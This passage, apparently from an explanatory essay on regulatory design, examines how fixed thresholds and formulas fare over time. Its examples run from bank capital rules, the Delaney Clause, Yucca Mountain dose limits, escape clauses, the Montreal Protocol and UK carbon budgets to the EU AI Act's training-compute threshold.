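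These definitions can change the capital a bank needs by millions of dollars. With an 8 percent requirement, $100 million of loans needs $8 million of capital if the loans count in full and $4 million if they count at half. In a separate law a week before it created the triggers, Congress itself ordered regulators to count many loans on apartment buildings at half their value. This may have been good housing policy, but it applied even if an examiner thought the loans were too risky to count at half.

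Outsiders can see influence over rule-writing more easily than influence over supervision. Regulators have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and they often vote in public. Supervision can be more informal. An official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said 95 percent of the corrections it wanted happened smoothly, sometimes with no more than "a bank examiner whispering in the ear of a compliance officer". InvestmentNews' *Biggest bounced check ever as bank failures cost U.S. $88B* also quotes economist Viral Acharya's complaint that the public can't see when such informal supervision goes badly.

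Major rule changes are also rare. By 2011 the thresholds hadn't changed since 1992, while examiners had made many thousands of judgments about individual banks. The industry therefore gets fewer chances to influence a rule, but one success can benefit every bank for years. Few people outside the industry take part because the subject is so technical.

The biggest recent fight began in July 2023, when regulators proposed new risk weights and other changes for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* puts the resulting increase in required capital at 9 percent. Banks threatened to sue and ran television advertisements during football games, and regulators never finalized the plan.

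Its replacement, which regulators proposed in March 2026, would raise required capital at the largest banks by 1.6 percent, but three other recent rules turn this into a net reduction of 6 percent. The Fed approved the proposals 6–1 in an open meeting. The dissenter, Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 effort, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise", according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. Trade groups still wanted larger reductions. In a public letter in June, Financial Services Forum's *Joint Trades Comment on Regulatory Capital and Standardized Approach* (2026), they objected to how regulators had calibrated the new weights.

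The banks clearly meant to influence the rule, and it changed substantially in their favor. But the 2024 election also brought in regulators who favored lighter requirements, and economists disagree about how much capital banks should hold, so Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would be hard to meet here.

One part of the 2026 package is stricter. Banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets would have to count unrealized losses on bonds they might sell, as the very largest banks already do. *AOCI reinclusion would strip $49.5bn from US bank capital* calculates that this would cut reported capital by $49.5 billion across 21 banks, phased in over five years. But the rule would exclude bonds that a bank plans to hold to maturity, where most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses were. The change would have lowered that bank's reported ratio from about 12 to about 10 percent, still comfortably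 above the threshold. On December 1, 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

Two looser requirements are already in force. Until recently, the main banking subsidiaries of the largest US groups needed a supplementary leverage ratio of 6 percent to be well capitalized. This ratio also covers some commitments that aren't on a bank's balance sheet. Regulators removed this test from the definition of "well capitalized" and set a separate standard of 3 percent plus up to 1 percentage point (OCC, 2025). They wanted the ratio to be a backstop, because a high leverage requirement discourages banks from holding safe assets with low returns. That concern is fair, since a leverage ratio treats a government bond like a risky loan. But a bank can now fall short of the separate standard and keep its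 "well capitalized" label.

The other change affects community banks, which can skip the risk-weighted tests if their leverage ratio is high enough. In April 2026 regulators lowered the required ratio from 9 to 8 percent, effective July 1, according to FDIC's *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio*. They also gave banks that fall below the requirement up to four quarters, instead of two, to recover before they must return to the ordinary tests. This writes a mild form of forbearance into the rule, though a bank just under 8 percent is well above the 4 percent leverage ratio at which mandatory restrictions begin.

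## When does a formula fail in new conditions?

The weakness in the bank triggers was no surprise, because auditors had told Congress in 1991 that a bank's reported capital can lag behind its losses. Other formulas failed because they relied on an assumption that later stopped being true or was never true. Scientists may learn to detect far smaller amounts of a chemical, or the harm may arrive after the formula's end date. People may start aiming for the number itself rather than what it measures, or a case may arise that nobody imagined.

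### A ban on any trace of a carcinogen

In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. The ban is called the Delaney Clause after Congressman James Delaney, who was angry that the FDA had allowed small residues of Aramite, a pesticide it knew to be a carcinogen. According to Judge Schroeder in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), scientists testified that nobody could determine a safe dose of such a chemical. Zero was therefore a defensible limit at the time.

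In practice, a limit of zero meant less than chemists could detect. Laboratories in the 1950s usually measured residues in parts per million. By the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion, which are a thousand times smaller, and for some chemicals parts per trillion. The limit therefore became at least a thousand times stricter without a vote in Congress. Researchers were also testing many more chemicals on animals, usually in very large doses, and finding more carcinogens.

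The results could be absurd. The FDA estimated that Orange No. 17, a dye used in cosmetics, carried a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 19 billion. If every American in the 1980s had used it, about 0.01 extra cancers would have been expected. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that a nearly identical clause covering dyes required the agency to ban Orange No. 17.

Pesticides caused more trouble because two sets of rules applied to them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could allow a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops if the benefits justified the risk. The residue could remain in processed food if its concentration stayed within the limit for the raw crop. But drying grapes into raisins can concentrate the residue. If the level in the raisins exceeded the limit for grapes, the pesticide counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. So the clause could ban a pesticide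 that became concentrated in processing and spare a more dangerous one that didn't. *The Current System*, a chapter in a National Academies report on this "Delaney paradox", attributes the paradox to the conflict between the two laws, the EPA's own practices, and growing knowledge of how toxic and widespread pesticides were.

In 1988 the EPA tried to create an exception. It had found that four pesticides caused cancer, but it went on permitting them in foods such as raisins, flour and peppermint oil because it considered the risk "de minimis", or too small to matter. The agency generally drew that line at a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, according to GAO (1994). If all 255 million Americans had faced that risk from one pesticide, it would have caused about 255 cancers over their lifetimes. The true figure was probably lower, because the EPA's method of estimating risk was deliberately cautious.

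Consumer and labor groups sued, and the appeals court threw out the exception in 1992. Judge Schroeder wrote that the EPA had no discretion once it found that an additive caused cancer, and that Congress had wanted this rigidity. Her opinion acknowledged that other critics also thought the clause unwise, but left any change to Congress. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in February 1993. The Los Angeles Times article *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that at least 32 pesticides then faced a possible ban. William Reilly, who had run the EPA, had warned that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones.

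Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act in July 1996 with no recorded opposition, and President Clinton signed it in August. Cross explains in *The Consequences of Consensus* that the act exempted pesticide residues from the clause. The EPA now has to find a "reasonable certainty" that a residue will do no harm, whether the food is raw or processed. The reform came 38 years after the original law and eight years after the EPA's attempt to soften it. The court's strictness may have helped, because the threat of bans gave farmers and pesticide makers a reason to accept a new standard.

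The clause still covers ordinary additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to ban the dye Red No. 3 from food because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, even though the agency said the dye doesn't cause cancer in humans the same way. A rule this strict protects very well against an industry that wants an exception, but it also blocked the EPA's fairly reasonable one.

### Ten thousand years, then a million

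In 2001 the EPA set a radiation limit for the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. For 10,000 years, a person living about 18 kilometers away could receive at most 15 millirem a year from the site. Americans get roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The Department of Energy also had to estimate doses after 10,000 years, but the rule set no limit on them.

The department expected releases to peak after about 400,000 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* (2008). The limit covered only the first 2.5 percent of that time. Such a cutoff can favor the worse design. Suppose one canister leaks slowly from year 5,000 and never gives anyone more than 20 millirem a year, while another leaks nothing until year 12,000 and then causes doses of 500. A 10,000-year limit of 15 millirem rejects the first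 canister and accepts the second.

The EPA had sensible reasons for stopping at 10,000 years. It used the same period for other long-lived hazardous waste, and several other countries used it for nuclear waste. Nobody knows what the climate will be like in 300,000 years or how people will live. A shorter period also focused attention on the parts of the repository that engineers can control.

But in 1992 Congress had told the EPA to base its standard on the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy concluded in 1995 that there was no scientific basis for a 10,000-year cutoff, because the geology of the site was predictable for about a million years. It recommended applying the limit at the time when the risk would be greatest.

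Nevada sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year cutoff in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The judges objected that the EPA had rejected the Academy's advice, which Congress required it to follow. They did not rule that 10,000 years was too short to be safe. They told the EPA to write a new standard or ask Congress for permission to ignore the advice, and hinted that the agency might have won if it had started from the Academy's recommendation and then adjusted it for practical reasons.

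The EPA's next proposal, in 2005, kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years but allowed 350 from then until year one million. The higher limit was about the difference in natural radiation between Colorado and the valley near the site. The EPA also wanted to judge the later period by the median of many computer simulations instead of the mean. If nine of ten simulations give a dose of 10 millirem and the other gives 2,000, the mean is 209 but the median is 10, so the median would not reflect the one disastrous result.

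Most commenters opposed the 350-millirem limit. EPA's final version, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), lowered the limit for the later period to 100 millirem and used the mean throughout.

The dose limit after the first 10,000 years is still almost seven times looser than the one before. The EPA argued that models can't distinguish small differences in dose so far ahead, and that international bodies accept 100 millirem a year as a limit for the public. Critics replied that 100 millirem a year over a 70-year life carries a cancer risk of about 4 in 1,000, which regulators wouldn't accept today. The Department of Energy expected doses to peak at only 2 millirem a year, well below either limit, but this estimate is reassuring only if the department's million-year model is roughly right.

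Nearly 40 years after its selection, the Yucca Mountain site is unfinished and abandoned (Patteson, 2026, *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*).

If the question had been left to the licensing officials, they would have faced the same problem of deciding how far ahead to look. Nevada could force a correction because Congress had required the EPA to follow the advice of outside scientists. Without that requirement, the court would probably have given the agency much more freedom to choose the time horizon.

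### The firm with 49 employees

In the early 1970s, British officials tried to control the money supply using its relationship with interest rates, which had been fairly steady, but the relationship broke down. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, concluded in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse once officials use them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

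One sign of this is bunching, when an unusually large number of firms or people end up just on the convenient side of a threshold. Under French labor law, for example, a firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

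A firm has a financial reason to stop growing at 49 employees if extra duties begin at 50. Suppose each worker brings in €10,000 a year more than they cost, and the duties cost €30,000 a year in total. The firm earns €490,000 with 49 workers but only €470,000 with 50, and it needs 52 to earn €490,000 again. A firm that can't expect to grow well past 52 is therefore better off staying at 49.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that the rules burdened larger firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. But Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier had found in 2010 that the bunching was much weaker in payroll records than in tax returns, which suggests that some firms adjusted the number of employees they reported instead of the number they employed.

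Bunching is a sign that a rule has failed if changing the measured number doesn't also reduce the harm. Many drivers stay just below a 75 mph limit, as intended, and slower driving is safer. But a French firm that stays at 49 employees doesn't make its workers any safer, and it deprives them of a works council.

It is harder to check whether a formula still works in new conditions when the harm is far in the future. Suppose a regulator approves waste canisters based on a two-year corrosion test. Ordinary metals that do well for two years may also last longest, so the test looks like a good proxy for durability. A manufacturer who knows about the test will search for an alloy that does especially well in it, perhaps because of a surface coating that wears off after 50 years. The test then becomes a much weaker predictor of how long a canister will last, and everyone who approved the canister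 will have died before the mistake is discovered.

### A plant that could run for two years

Even a formula with an accurate measure, a suitable horizon and no one gaming it may have to be applied to a case its authors did not foresee. The delegation model of plant inspections gives a rough idea of how much this matters. When no plant could safely run for more than a year and the regulator was too lenient by 0.2, the best cap was 0.8, and it reduced the expected loss by about 0.011 per decision compared with full discretion.

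Now add a rare type of plant that can safely run for 2 years. With the cap, the plant has to stop after 0.8 years, and the loss is (2 − 0.8)², or 1.44. With discretion, the regulator allows 2.2 years and the loss is only 0.04. The cap therefore costs 1.40 more than discretion for this plant. If p is the probability that a decision concerns such a plant, the cap is worthwhile only when

0.0107(1 − p) > 1.40p,

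which means that p must be below about 1 in 130. A regulator who makes ten of these decisions a year would only have to meet the strange plant once every 13 years to wipe out the benefit of the cap.

Raising the cap slightly doesn't solve the problem. If the rare plant comes up once in 100 decisions, the best cap below one year is about 0.87 years, and the expected loss is 0.043, compared with 0.040 under discretion. A cap of two years would suit the rare plant, but it would never restrain the regulator at an ordinary plant, where the regulator never wants more than 1.2 years.

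A rule that limits officials in only one direction does harm only when new conditions call for moving in that direction. A cap on leniency does no harm when a plant turns out to be unusually fragile, because officials can still be stricter than usual. But a deadline for approving a drug or a reactor limits how strict they can be, so it is risky when a new danger appears. Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide only because she could keep restarting the 60-day clock.

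The regulator may also misjudge a plant that nobody expected. Suppose the plant looks as if it could run for two years but needs an inspection after 0.1 of a year. A regulator with full discretion would allow 2.2 years, for a loss of 4.41. With the cap, the loss would be 0.49, which is 3.92 less. If more than about a quarter of the plants that look this good are really this bad, the cap is worth keeping even for plants outside the range considered when it was written.

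This is a good reason to set firm limits on how permissive regulators can be with a technology they barely understand. But those limits do harm when the unexpected development is an improvement, such as a safer reactor that the old rules make too expensive to build. This harm is easy to overlook because a plant that was never built doesn't prompt an investigation, as an accident would.

### Do simple rules cope better with uncertainty?

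*The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a paper by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, argues that financial regulators should look for simple rules. People usually respond to an unpredictable world by asking for more expert judgment or a more detailed rulebook. But a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant, and the paper recommends similarly simple rules for regulation. It objects that complex rules are expensive to follow, rely on models that fit the past too closely, and encourage people to focus on satisfying the rules.

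Their best evidence came from the financial crisis. They looked at about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006 and asked which measures would have predicted the failures that followed. The simple leverage ratio predicted them better than the ratio based on elaborate risk weights.

Later work supports them. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman et al., 2021) found that simple indicators such as leverage often beat more complex ones at predicting failure among large banks in several countries. Baker Institute (2018) compared capital ratios with banks' share-price volatility and found that banks with higher leverage ratios were less risky, while those with higher risk-weighted ratios were, if anything, slightly riskier.

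A simple rule can win because a complicated one has more numbers to get wrong. Suppose a formula for predicting failures has k weights, which its designers estimate from n past cases. Its avoidable error on new cases is then very roughly

B + kσ²/n,

where B is the error from leaving out things that matter and σ² is the amount of random noise. Let σ² be 1. A simple formula with one weight might have a B of 0.1, while a complex one with 20 weights leaves nothing out and has a B of zero. With 50 past cases, the simple formula's error is 0.12 and the complex one's is 0.40. The complex formula does better only when there are more than 190 cases. Simulations by Aikman and colleagues point the same way: simple methods are more likely to win when data are scarce and extreme events are relatively common. Nuclear accidents and banking crises fit that description well.

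However, this is mainly an argument against complexity. Haldane wanted supervision to be "less rules-focussed and more judgment-based", with more experienced regulators and a smaller rulebook. The bank data don't show whether a simple ratio should automatically trigger a penalty, because predicting failures is different from controlling banks that know about the penalty.

Goodhart's law is especially relevant here. Before the crisis, the international capital agreements set no limit on leverage, so many of the banks in the sample had little reason to manipulate the leverage ratio. If they had manipulated it, it might have predicted failure less well. Some evidence suggests that after the United States imposed a tougher leverage rule on its largest banks, they moved toward riskier securities, though not toward riskier loans. Such a shift is expected when a rule treats safe and risky assets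 alike.

A simple ratio can also miss what the underlying accounts omit. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital left out the losses on its bonds, so dividing that capital by total assets instead of risk-weighted assets wouldn't have revealed them.

The case for a simple rule is strongest when a regulator has a few past failures to learn from and the next one is likely to resemble them. It is weaker when something the rule ignores changes. The Delaney Clause was too simple to be overfitted to past cases, but Congress had no way to allow for later instruments that could detect a chemical at a thousandth of the concentration previously detectable.

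## How can a rule be revised and still bind?

Congress took 38 years to exempt pesticides from the Delaney Clause, while many governments loosened their fiscal limits within a few years of the pandemic. A rule does not bind people who can change it at will. Forbidding all changes doesn't work either, because the rule will eventually be wrong, and officials will then ignore it or look for a way around it. Most rules designed to avoid both problems can be changed, but the process is difficult, slow or dependent on someone else's consent.

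### Putting a price on exceptions

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) considers a government that appoints a strict central banker, as Rogoff had proposed, but can dismiss the banker only by accepting a loss. The banker can ignore the government's wishes in ordinary times and has to give way only after an extreme shock.

Suppose workers expect 3 percent inflation, and the government can overrule the stricter banker from the earlier example but incurs a political penalty of 1, on the same scale as the loss formula. After an oil shock that would cut output by 3 percent, the banker sets inflation at 3.6 percent. The government would prefer 4.7 percent, but overruling the banker would reduce its loss by only 0.85 before the penalty, so it does nothing. After a shock twice as large, the banker would prefer 4.2 percent and the government 5.7 percent, and overruling the banker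 would reduce the government's loss by 1.6 before the penalty. The banker therefore lets inflation rise to about 4.5 percent, just enough to keep the government from overruling.

If the government could overrule the banker without penalty, it would do so every year, and inflation in a normal year would be 4 percent instead of 3. The British Treasury has a power like the one in the model. It can give the Bank of England orders on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", but an order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. No government has used this power.

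Lohmann later argued in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that the penalty for breaking a commitment comes from an audience, such as voters or investors, that notices the breach. This is a problem for long-lived hazards, because a regulator who quietly relaxes a rule for a waste site may have no such audience.

Trade agreements need exceptions too, since a government that has promised low tariffs may later face intense pressure from a struggling industry. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modeled two countries that agree to lower their trade barriers without knowing how strong this pressure will be. An escape clause lets either country break the rules temporarily, without retaliation, if it pays a penalty. They found that when political pressure is uncertain, the clause makes an agreement easier to reach and more likely to last.

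The penalty for using an escape clause can be too small or too large. Suppose a country would lose 10 by leaving an agreement for good, and protecting an industry for a year is worth 2 to its leaders in an ordinary year, 5 in a bad one and 12 in a terrible one. With a penalty of 1, they would use the clause every year. With a penalty of 15, they would never use it, but in a terrible year they would quit the agreement. With a penalty of 4, they would comply in ordinary years and use the clause in bad and terrible ones, staying in the agreement throughout.

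A well-chosen penalty for using an escape clause is of little use if a country can escape the rule another way with a smaller penalty. Under the main escape clause of the postwar trade agreement, the GATT, a country had to compensate its trading partners or accept equivalent retaliation. It could avoid both by accusing foreign firms of "dumping", or selling unfairly cheaply. Rosendorff and Milner cite economists who called antidumping laws "a poor man's" escape clause.

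Escape clauses can also help cause the emergencies they are meant for. In 1990 Britain promised to keep the pound within a fixed range against other European currencies, but investors knew it could leave the arrangement. On September 16, 1992, those who expected it to leave sold so many pounds that the government withdrew that evening. The firm in the licensing example created its own case for a waiver in much the same way.

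### Why checking has to be cheap

A legislature can check whether an official deserves an exception instead of charging for it. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, added audits to the delegation model. The official can choose any action up to a limit or ask for an audit. If the audit shows that the facts justify going well past the limit, the official is allowed the right action. They proved that this arrangement is the best possible if audits are cheap enough.

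The inspection example, in which the regulator is too lenient by 0.2 of a year and the best cap is 0.8, shows why the cost of an audit is so important. Suppose an independent engineer can find out the right interval for any plant, at a cost measured on the same scale. The best simple limit with an escape clause is then:

| Cost of an audit | Limit without an audit | Share of plants audited | Expected loss, including audits |
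|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.05 years | 90% | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 years | 80% | 0.009 |
| 0.0225 | 0.15 years | 70% | 0.018 |
| More than 0.04 | 0.80 years | None | 0.029 |

When audits are cheap, the legislature can set a very tight limit, because a plant that can safely run much longer will get permission to do so. Even then, auditing a plant that could run only slightly past the limit isn't worth the cost. Once an audit costs more than 0.04, its cost exceeds the loss from the leniency it would correct, and the legislature does better with the old cap and no audits.

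Halac and Yared found that when audits are somewhat expensive, it can be better to audit only middling requests and allow the largest ones unchecked. This saves on audits, but the unchecked option has to be so extreme that an official with a middling case won't want it, which creates some waste that the legislature would later be tempted to correct. If the legislature can't commit to tolerating that waste, the ordinary limit with an escape clause is best whenever audits are worth having.

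Halac and Yared's main model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. No audit can confirm that a canister will last 100,000 years, although an engineer can measure the thickness of a pipe in an afternoon. An escape clause for a long-lived hazard should therefore depend on something that can be checked now. Its wording also matters. Halac and Yared note that Germany once allowed extra borrowing for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe almost any recession, but later required a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control. The newer wording gave judges specific conditions to test when they struck down the €60 billion transfer in 2023.

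### Six ways to change a rule

Escape clauses deal with temporary problems. If the rule itself has become wrong, someone has to change it, and each way of doing so can be abused.

| Tool | How the rule changes | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | The limit moves with a published figure | Whoever chooses or compiles the figure |
| Scheduled review | Officials must reconsider the rule by a set date | Officials who always approve the existing rule, or lobbyists who prepare for the date |
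| Expiry date | The rule ends unless legislators renew it | Anyone who can block a vote |
| Supermajority | A change needs more than half the votes | A minority that charges for its support |
| Delegated updating | An agency or committee changes the numbers | The regulated industry, or politicians who appoint the members |
| Ratchet | Tightening is easier than loosening | Firms that can meet a stricter limit when their rivals can't |

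Indexing works well for predictable changes such as inflation. If Congress had tied the nuclear waste fee of 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour to consumer prices, the fee would have reached about 0.24 cents by the time collection stopped in 2014. But from 2007 Argentina's government published inflation figures far below the true rate, which reduced what it owed on inflation-linked bonds.

A scheduled review doesn't guarantee a change, as the waste fee showed. A review is more useful if outsiders see the evidence and officials have to give reasons for leaving the rule unchanged.

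Expiry dates are a poor choice for the basic protections against a long-lived hazard. The US ban on many semiautomatic weapons ended in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, without a vote to repeal it. A waste site would lose its protections in the same way if a distracted or deadlocked legislature failed to renew them. An expiry date suits an exception much better, but many fiscal escape clauses lack one.

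A supermajority requirement can keep an outdated limit in place for years and let a minority demand concessions for its votes, as Germany's Greens did in 2025. An agency with delegated power to update the limit can act much faster, but the industry will lobby it, as banks do over risk weights. A legislature can reduce this danger by restricting how far the agency may move the limit and requiring it to publish independent advice first.

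A ratchet protects against gradual weakening. US law, for example, doesn't let the Department of Energy weaken its energy-efficiency standards for appliances. But a strict ratchet locks in honest mistakes that make a rule too strict. Suppose the right limit on a chemical is 100, and ten reviews each produce an independent estimate that is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120. If the limit can only go down, it will end up at about 84 on average, even though the estimates are unbiased.

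### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone and can remain in the atmosphere for decades or longer. In September 1987, while the science was still uncertain, governments agreed to limit them.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* originally required countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s, with a delay for developing countries. The parties could have cancelled that cut by a two-thirds vote. Research published after the signing strengthened the case against CFCs, and Talbot notes in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that the treaty needed changes almost immediately. The treaty's drafters had expected this and provided for regular assessments of the scientific, environmental,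 technical and economic evidence.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on a chemical it already covers by making an "adjustment". According to the text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, they must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and national parliaments don't have to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after official notice, according to the treaty text in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

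At first, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the biggest users a lot of power. Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties, so neither group can now outvote the other. The amendment also set up a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance, which made it easier for them to accept tighter limits.

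The parties used adjustments quickly. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut in consumption with a complete phaseout of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992, a little over five years after agreeing to the original cut, they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. Other adjustments have been small. In December 1995 the parties lowered a percentage in the formula for HCFCs, which are less harmful substitutes for CFCs, from 3.1 to 2.8, as recorded in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) set August 5, 1996, as the date the change took effect for every party.

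In practice the parties have reached these decisions by consensus, but a country that knows others can outvote it has less reason to hold out. The parties can also use the procedure to loosen controls, as they did in 2018 when they allowed a few continued uses of HCFCs, such as servicing old fire-suppression equipment.

The treaty also has an escape clause for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages ozone. Countries can keep using it for "critical uses" after the phaseout date, but the other parties have to agree and a technical committee examines each request. In 2005, the first year of the phaseout in developed countries, the United States received exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The exemptions shrank as farmers found alternatives, and the United States stopped requesting them for growing crops after 2016. Repeated checking probably helped, because countries had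 to explain in each request why the alternatives still didn't work.

To add a new kind of chemical, the parties need an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016 they agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it ten years later. Global production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Most developed countries must cut theirs by 85 percent by 2036, while developing countries have until 2045 or 2047 to make their final cuts.

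By November 2026, the parties had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. At their meeting that month, they agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. They did not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23 emissions still differ from what countries report, and the parties asked for more research and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. Air samples are a fairly cheap way to check the world's total emissions, but tracing them to a particular factory is harder.

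The voting rule is only part of the reason for this record. Relatively few companies made CFCs, substitutes arrived quickly, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A country may withdraw with a year's notice, so the majority's power over the minority depends on countries valuing membership more than the freedom to use the chemical. If the substitutes had been much more expensive, the same procedure might have driven countries away.

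### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's *Climate Change Act 2008* set up a similar system at the national level. It requires the government to meet an emissions target for 2050 and to set a carbon budget, which limits emissions, for each five-year period before then. Ministers must set each budget about 12 years before its period begins. They have to consider the advice of an independent committee and publish their reasons if they choose a different level from the one it recommends. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the budget.

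Changing a target is deliberately harder than setting one. Ministers can change the percentage for 2050 only in response to significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy, unless they are changing which emissions count. A new government can't change it merely because it dislikes the target. Ministers can't revoke a carbon budget once the deadline for setting it has passed. According to the official notes to the *Climate Change Act 2008*, they can alter it only if the factors behind the original decision have changed significantly. Once the budget period has begun, those changes must have happened since it began. Altering a budget also requires the committee's advice and Parliament's approval.

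These conditions are still fairly loose. It only has to appear to the minister that a significant change has occurred, and the factors considered in setting a budget include the economy, public finances and household energy costs. A severe recession might therefore justify a higher limit. Ministers also help choose the committee's members, so a determined government could appoint people who would give it more convenient advice.

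The government's *Carbon Budgets* guidance gives the limits so far, in millions of tonnes of greenhouse gases measured as carbon dioxide:

| Period | Limit | Average per year | Result or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 604 | Met, with 1% to spare |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 556 | Met, with 14% to spare |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 509 | Met, with 15% to spare |
| 2023–27 | 1,950 | 390 | Final statement due by May 2029 |
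| 2028–32 | 1,725 | 345 | Set in 2016 |
| 2033–37 | 965 | 193 | Set in 2021 |
| 2038–42 | 535 | 107 | Set in 2026 |

Meeting three budgets in a row is impressive, though the financial crisis and the pandemic made it easier. The large surpluses can weaken later limits because the act lets ministers carry them forward. Carrying forward the whole 2018–22 surplus of 391 million tonnes would increase the next budget by 20 percent, and the committee advised against it.

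In 2019 the government changed the 2050 target from an 80 percent cut to net zero, under which the country may emit no more greenhouse gas than it removes. The act made this easy because international policy had changed and the committee recommended the new target. But the government did not change the existing carbon budgets, which officials had designed for the old target. The average annual limit therefore drops by 44 percent between the 2028–32 and 2033–37 budgets, even though the later budget also covers international flights and shipping. A system that protects budgets from being loosened can still leave them too weak when the target becomes stricter.

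Ministers have had more trouble writing credible plans than setting targets. Evans (2026), in a *Q&A* for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that no government has rejected the committee's advice on the level of a budget. However, campaign groups won court challenges in 2022 and 2024 to two Conservative governments' plans for meeting the budgets. Those cases led to the latest plan, from October 2025. Courts can make ministers explain how they will meet a target, which is useful long before anyone knows whether they have met it. But a minister who misses a budget faces no fixed penalty.

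The committee recommended the seventh budget in February 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025). The energy secretary, Ed Miliband, laid it before Parliament on June 2, 2026 (Miliband 2026), four weeks before the legal deadline. The government accepted the committee's number but not all of its reasoning. Evans notes that the government put the net investment cost at about 1.2 percent of GDP a year, compared with the committee's 0.2 percent, partly because it expected technology costs to fall more slowly and relied less on people changing their diets and flying habits.

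Parliament approved the budget later in June, but without the broad agreement of 2008, when members of Parliament backed the act by 463 votes to 5. Holder (2026), in *'A decisive moment'*, reports a comfortable majority in the House of Commons, with the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed. Both parties have promised to abandon the 2050 goal, and a new Parliament can repeal the whole act by simple majority without proving that the science has changed. A government that wants looser limits under the Montreal Protocol has to persuade other countries or leave, whereas in Britain it only has to win an election. Britain will hold at least two general elections before the seventh budget begins in 2038.

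## How have AI thresholds written into law held up?

The European Union's AI Act puts extra safety duties on the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models were above that threshold when EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. By mid-2025 there were more than 30, and France, Germany, industry and many experts had called for a higher threshold. The European Commission can raise it without new legislation but had not done so when it began enforcing the duties in August 2026.

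### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. For a language model, the usual estimate for the main phase, called pretraining, is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the internal numbers training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is just over the threshold.

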